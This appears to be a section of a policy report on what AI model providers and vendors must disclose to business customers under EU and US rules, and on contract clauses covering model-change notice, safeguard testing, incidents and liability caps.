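### European duties, party by party

**Model providers.** Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

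- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- how it works with outside software, and how much input it accepts
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected it

The provider has to keep the documentation up to date, but Annex XII doesn't require security test results, details of filters or advance notice of a new version. This duty began in August 2025, though models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. Many open-weight models under free licences are exempt, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

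Northmere could use these rights to fill some of the gaps in its list, but the article doesn't require Northmere to pass the answers to customers. Halden would also have to publish a summary of its training content and give regulators the fuller technical file on request. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

A vendor that retrains a model heavily can become a provider itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor said it used roughly three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as went into the base model, so it would probably be a provider if it offered Composer in the EU. But Article 53(1)(b) protects companies that build on a model, and Cursor offers Composer only in its own product.

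The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including installed software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. They must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

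This disclosure reaches customers directly, but only after an attack. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. According to the published evidence, all six named Copilot attacks were demonstrations, so none would have met that condition.

The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. The servers behind an assistant in an installed word processor probably qualify. A service that customers use only through a browser usually falls outside the Act, although separate EU rules on network security may apply to its operator. A model rented from another company is harder to classify, because that company designed it for general sale.

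CISA notes that the Act requires a product's technical documentation to include a bill of materials. This requirement takes effect on 11 December 2027. Regulators can demand the bill of materials, but the manufacturer decides whether to share it with customers.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have had stronger rights since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Their technology contracts must cover termination, data locations, subcontracting and help during incidents. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the firm inspect and audit the supplier. A mail assistant that staff could easily do without might not meet that condition.

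European supervisors also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations, but an ordinary customer has no right to see the inspection files.

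### American rules for government and other buyers

The United States has no general federal law requiring vendors to give business customers this kind of information. It relies more on the government's power as a buyer, and a few states require disclosure to the public or to business users.

| Rule | Who has to disclose | What buyers can learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office memo M-26-04 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Acceptable-use rules, model or system documentation, and a way to report problems | Issued December 2025; agencies had until March 2026 to adapt |
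| Budget office memo M-26-05 | Software suppliers, if the agency asks | A bill of materials, if the contract requires one | Issued January 2026; replaced a uniform security declaration |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use, including those that substantially modify a model | A published summary of the training data | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A published report with each new model; incident reports go to the state | In force since January 2026 |

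An agency can ask for more than the minimum, including information about training, evaluations and another company's changes to the model. The order behind the first memo directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. A private company can copy the agency's questions into its own contract, but it may lack the buying power to get answers.

California's training-data law could apply to a vendor that retrains someone else's model, while SB 53 mostly concerns the original provider. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have helped business users more directly. It required developers of systems used in important decisions, such as hiring, to tell the businesses using them about training data, known limitations and testing. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, so buyers should check its current text.

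### What a contract can add

Many business customers already receive some notice about AI suppliers because European data protection law requires it. A company that handles personal data for a customer under a general authorisation must tell the customer about new subprocessors and give it a chance to object.

When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's Claude in Copilot in September 2025, an administrator had to switch it on, and Anthropic's own terms applied. Anthropic then became a Microsoft subprocessor, and Microsoft enabled Claude by default for most business customers on 7 January 2026. The change improved customers' contractual position, because Microsoft was now responsible for Anthropic's handling of their data. But a customer whose administrator missed the notice of the change could start sending data to another company without deciding to. At the time, Microsoft's promise to keep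 European customers' data within Europe did not cover Claude, which helps explain why Microsoft left it off by default there.

A subprocessor list shows which companies handle personal data, not which models they run. If Anthropic replaces one version of Claude with another, the list stays the same. The list also would not reveal Composer 2's origin, because it would name the company hosting the model rather than Moonshot. Customers therefore need a separate clause that requires the vendor to notify them when it changes the model, the version or a major safeguard. The clause could require 30 days' notice, except for urgent security fixes, to give customers time to repeat their tests.

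Buyers also need permission to test the software. Many terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so even a simple acceptance test could breach the contract. The vendor should give written consent and confirm that its model provider and host agree, because it can't waive their rules.

Incident clauses often apply only after a confirmed breach of personal data, so a leak of source code or a confidential price list might not trigger them. The clause should cover all of the customer's data and flaws that could have exposed it, and should require the vendor to keep the relevant logs.

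Liability caps limit what any of these promises is worth. A common cap is the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months. With 500 users at $30 a month, that comes to:

500 × $30 × 12 = $180,000

Suppose a contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and the customer pays $180,000 a year. If a leak costs the customer $2 million, it can recover at most 9% of the loss. If the vendor has 100 such customers and the same flaw in a rented model affects them all, their claims could reach $18 million. If the vendor pays its model provider $1 million a year under a similar cap, it can recover at most $1 million from the provider and must cover the other $17 million itself. A higher cap for data breaches helps a customer only if the vendor has the money or insurance to pay.

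### The providers' case for withholding information

Providers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Training methods and carefully chosen data can be expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy them from a detailed enough description. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to give up trade secrets. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act protects trade secrets. A less respectable motive is that a detailed list of training data could help copyright owners sue providers.

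The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A working jailbreak or the exact threshold of a filter would help attackers immediately. The name of a base model might help them choose which known attacks to try, but it is hard to keep secret for long, as Cursor found with Composer 2.

Customers can make most of their decisions without the model's weights or training details. An exact version label, the date of the last change and the name of the host reveal little that a competitor could copy. A provider could share test results and the origin of a base model under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent auditor check them. The vendor would then need permission to pass the relevant findings to the customer, because its confidentiality agreement with the provider could otherwise prevent it from doing so.
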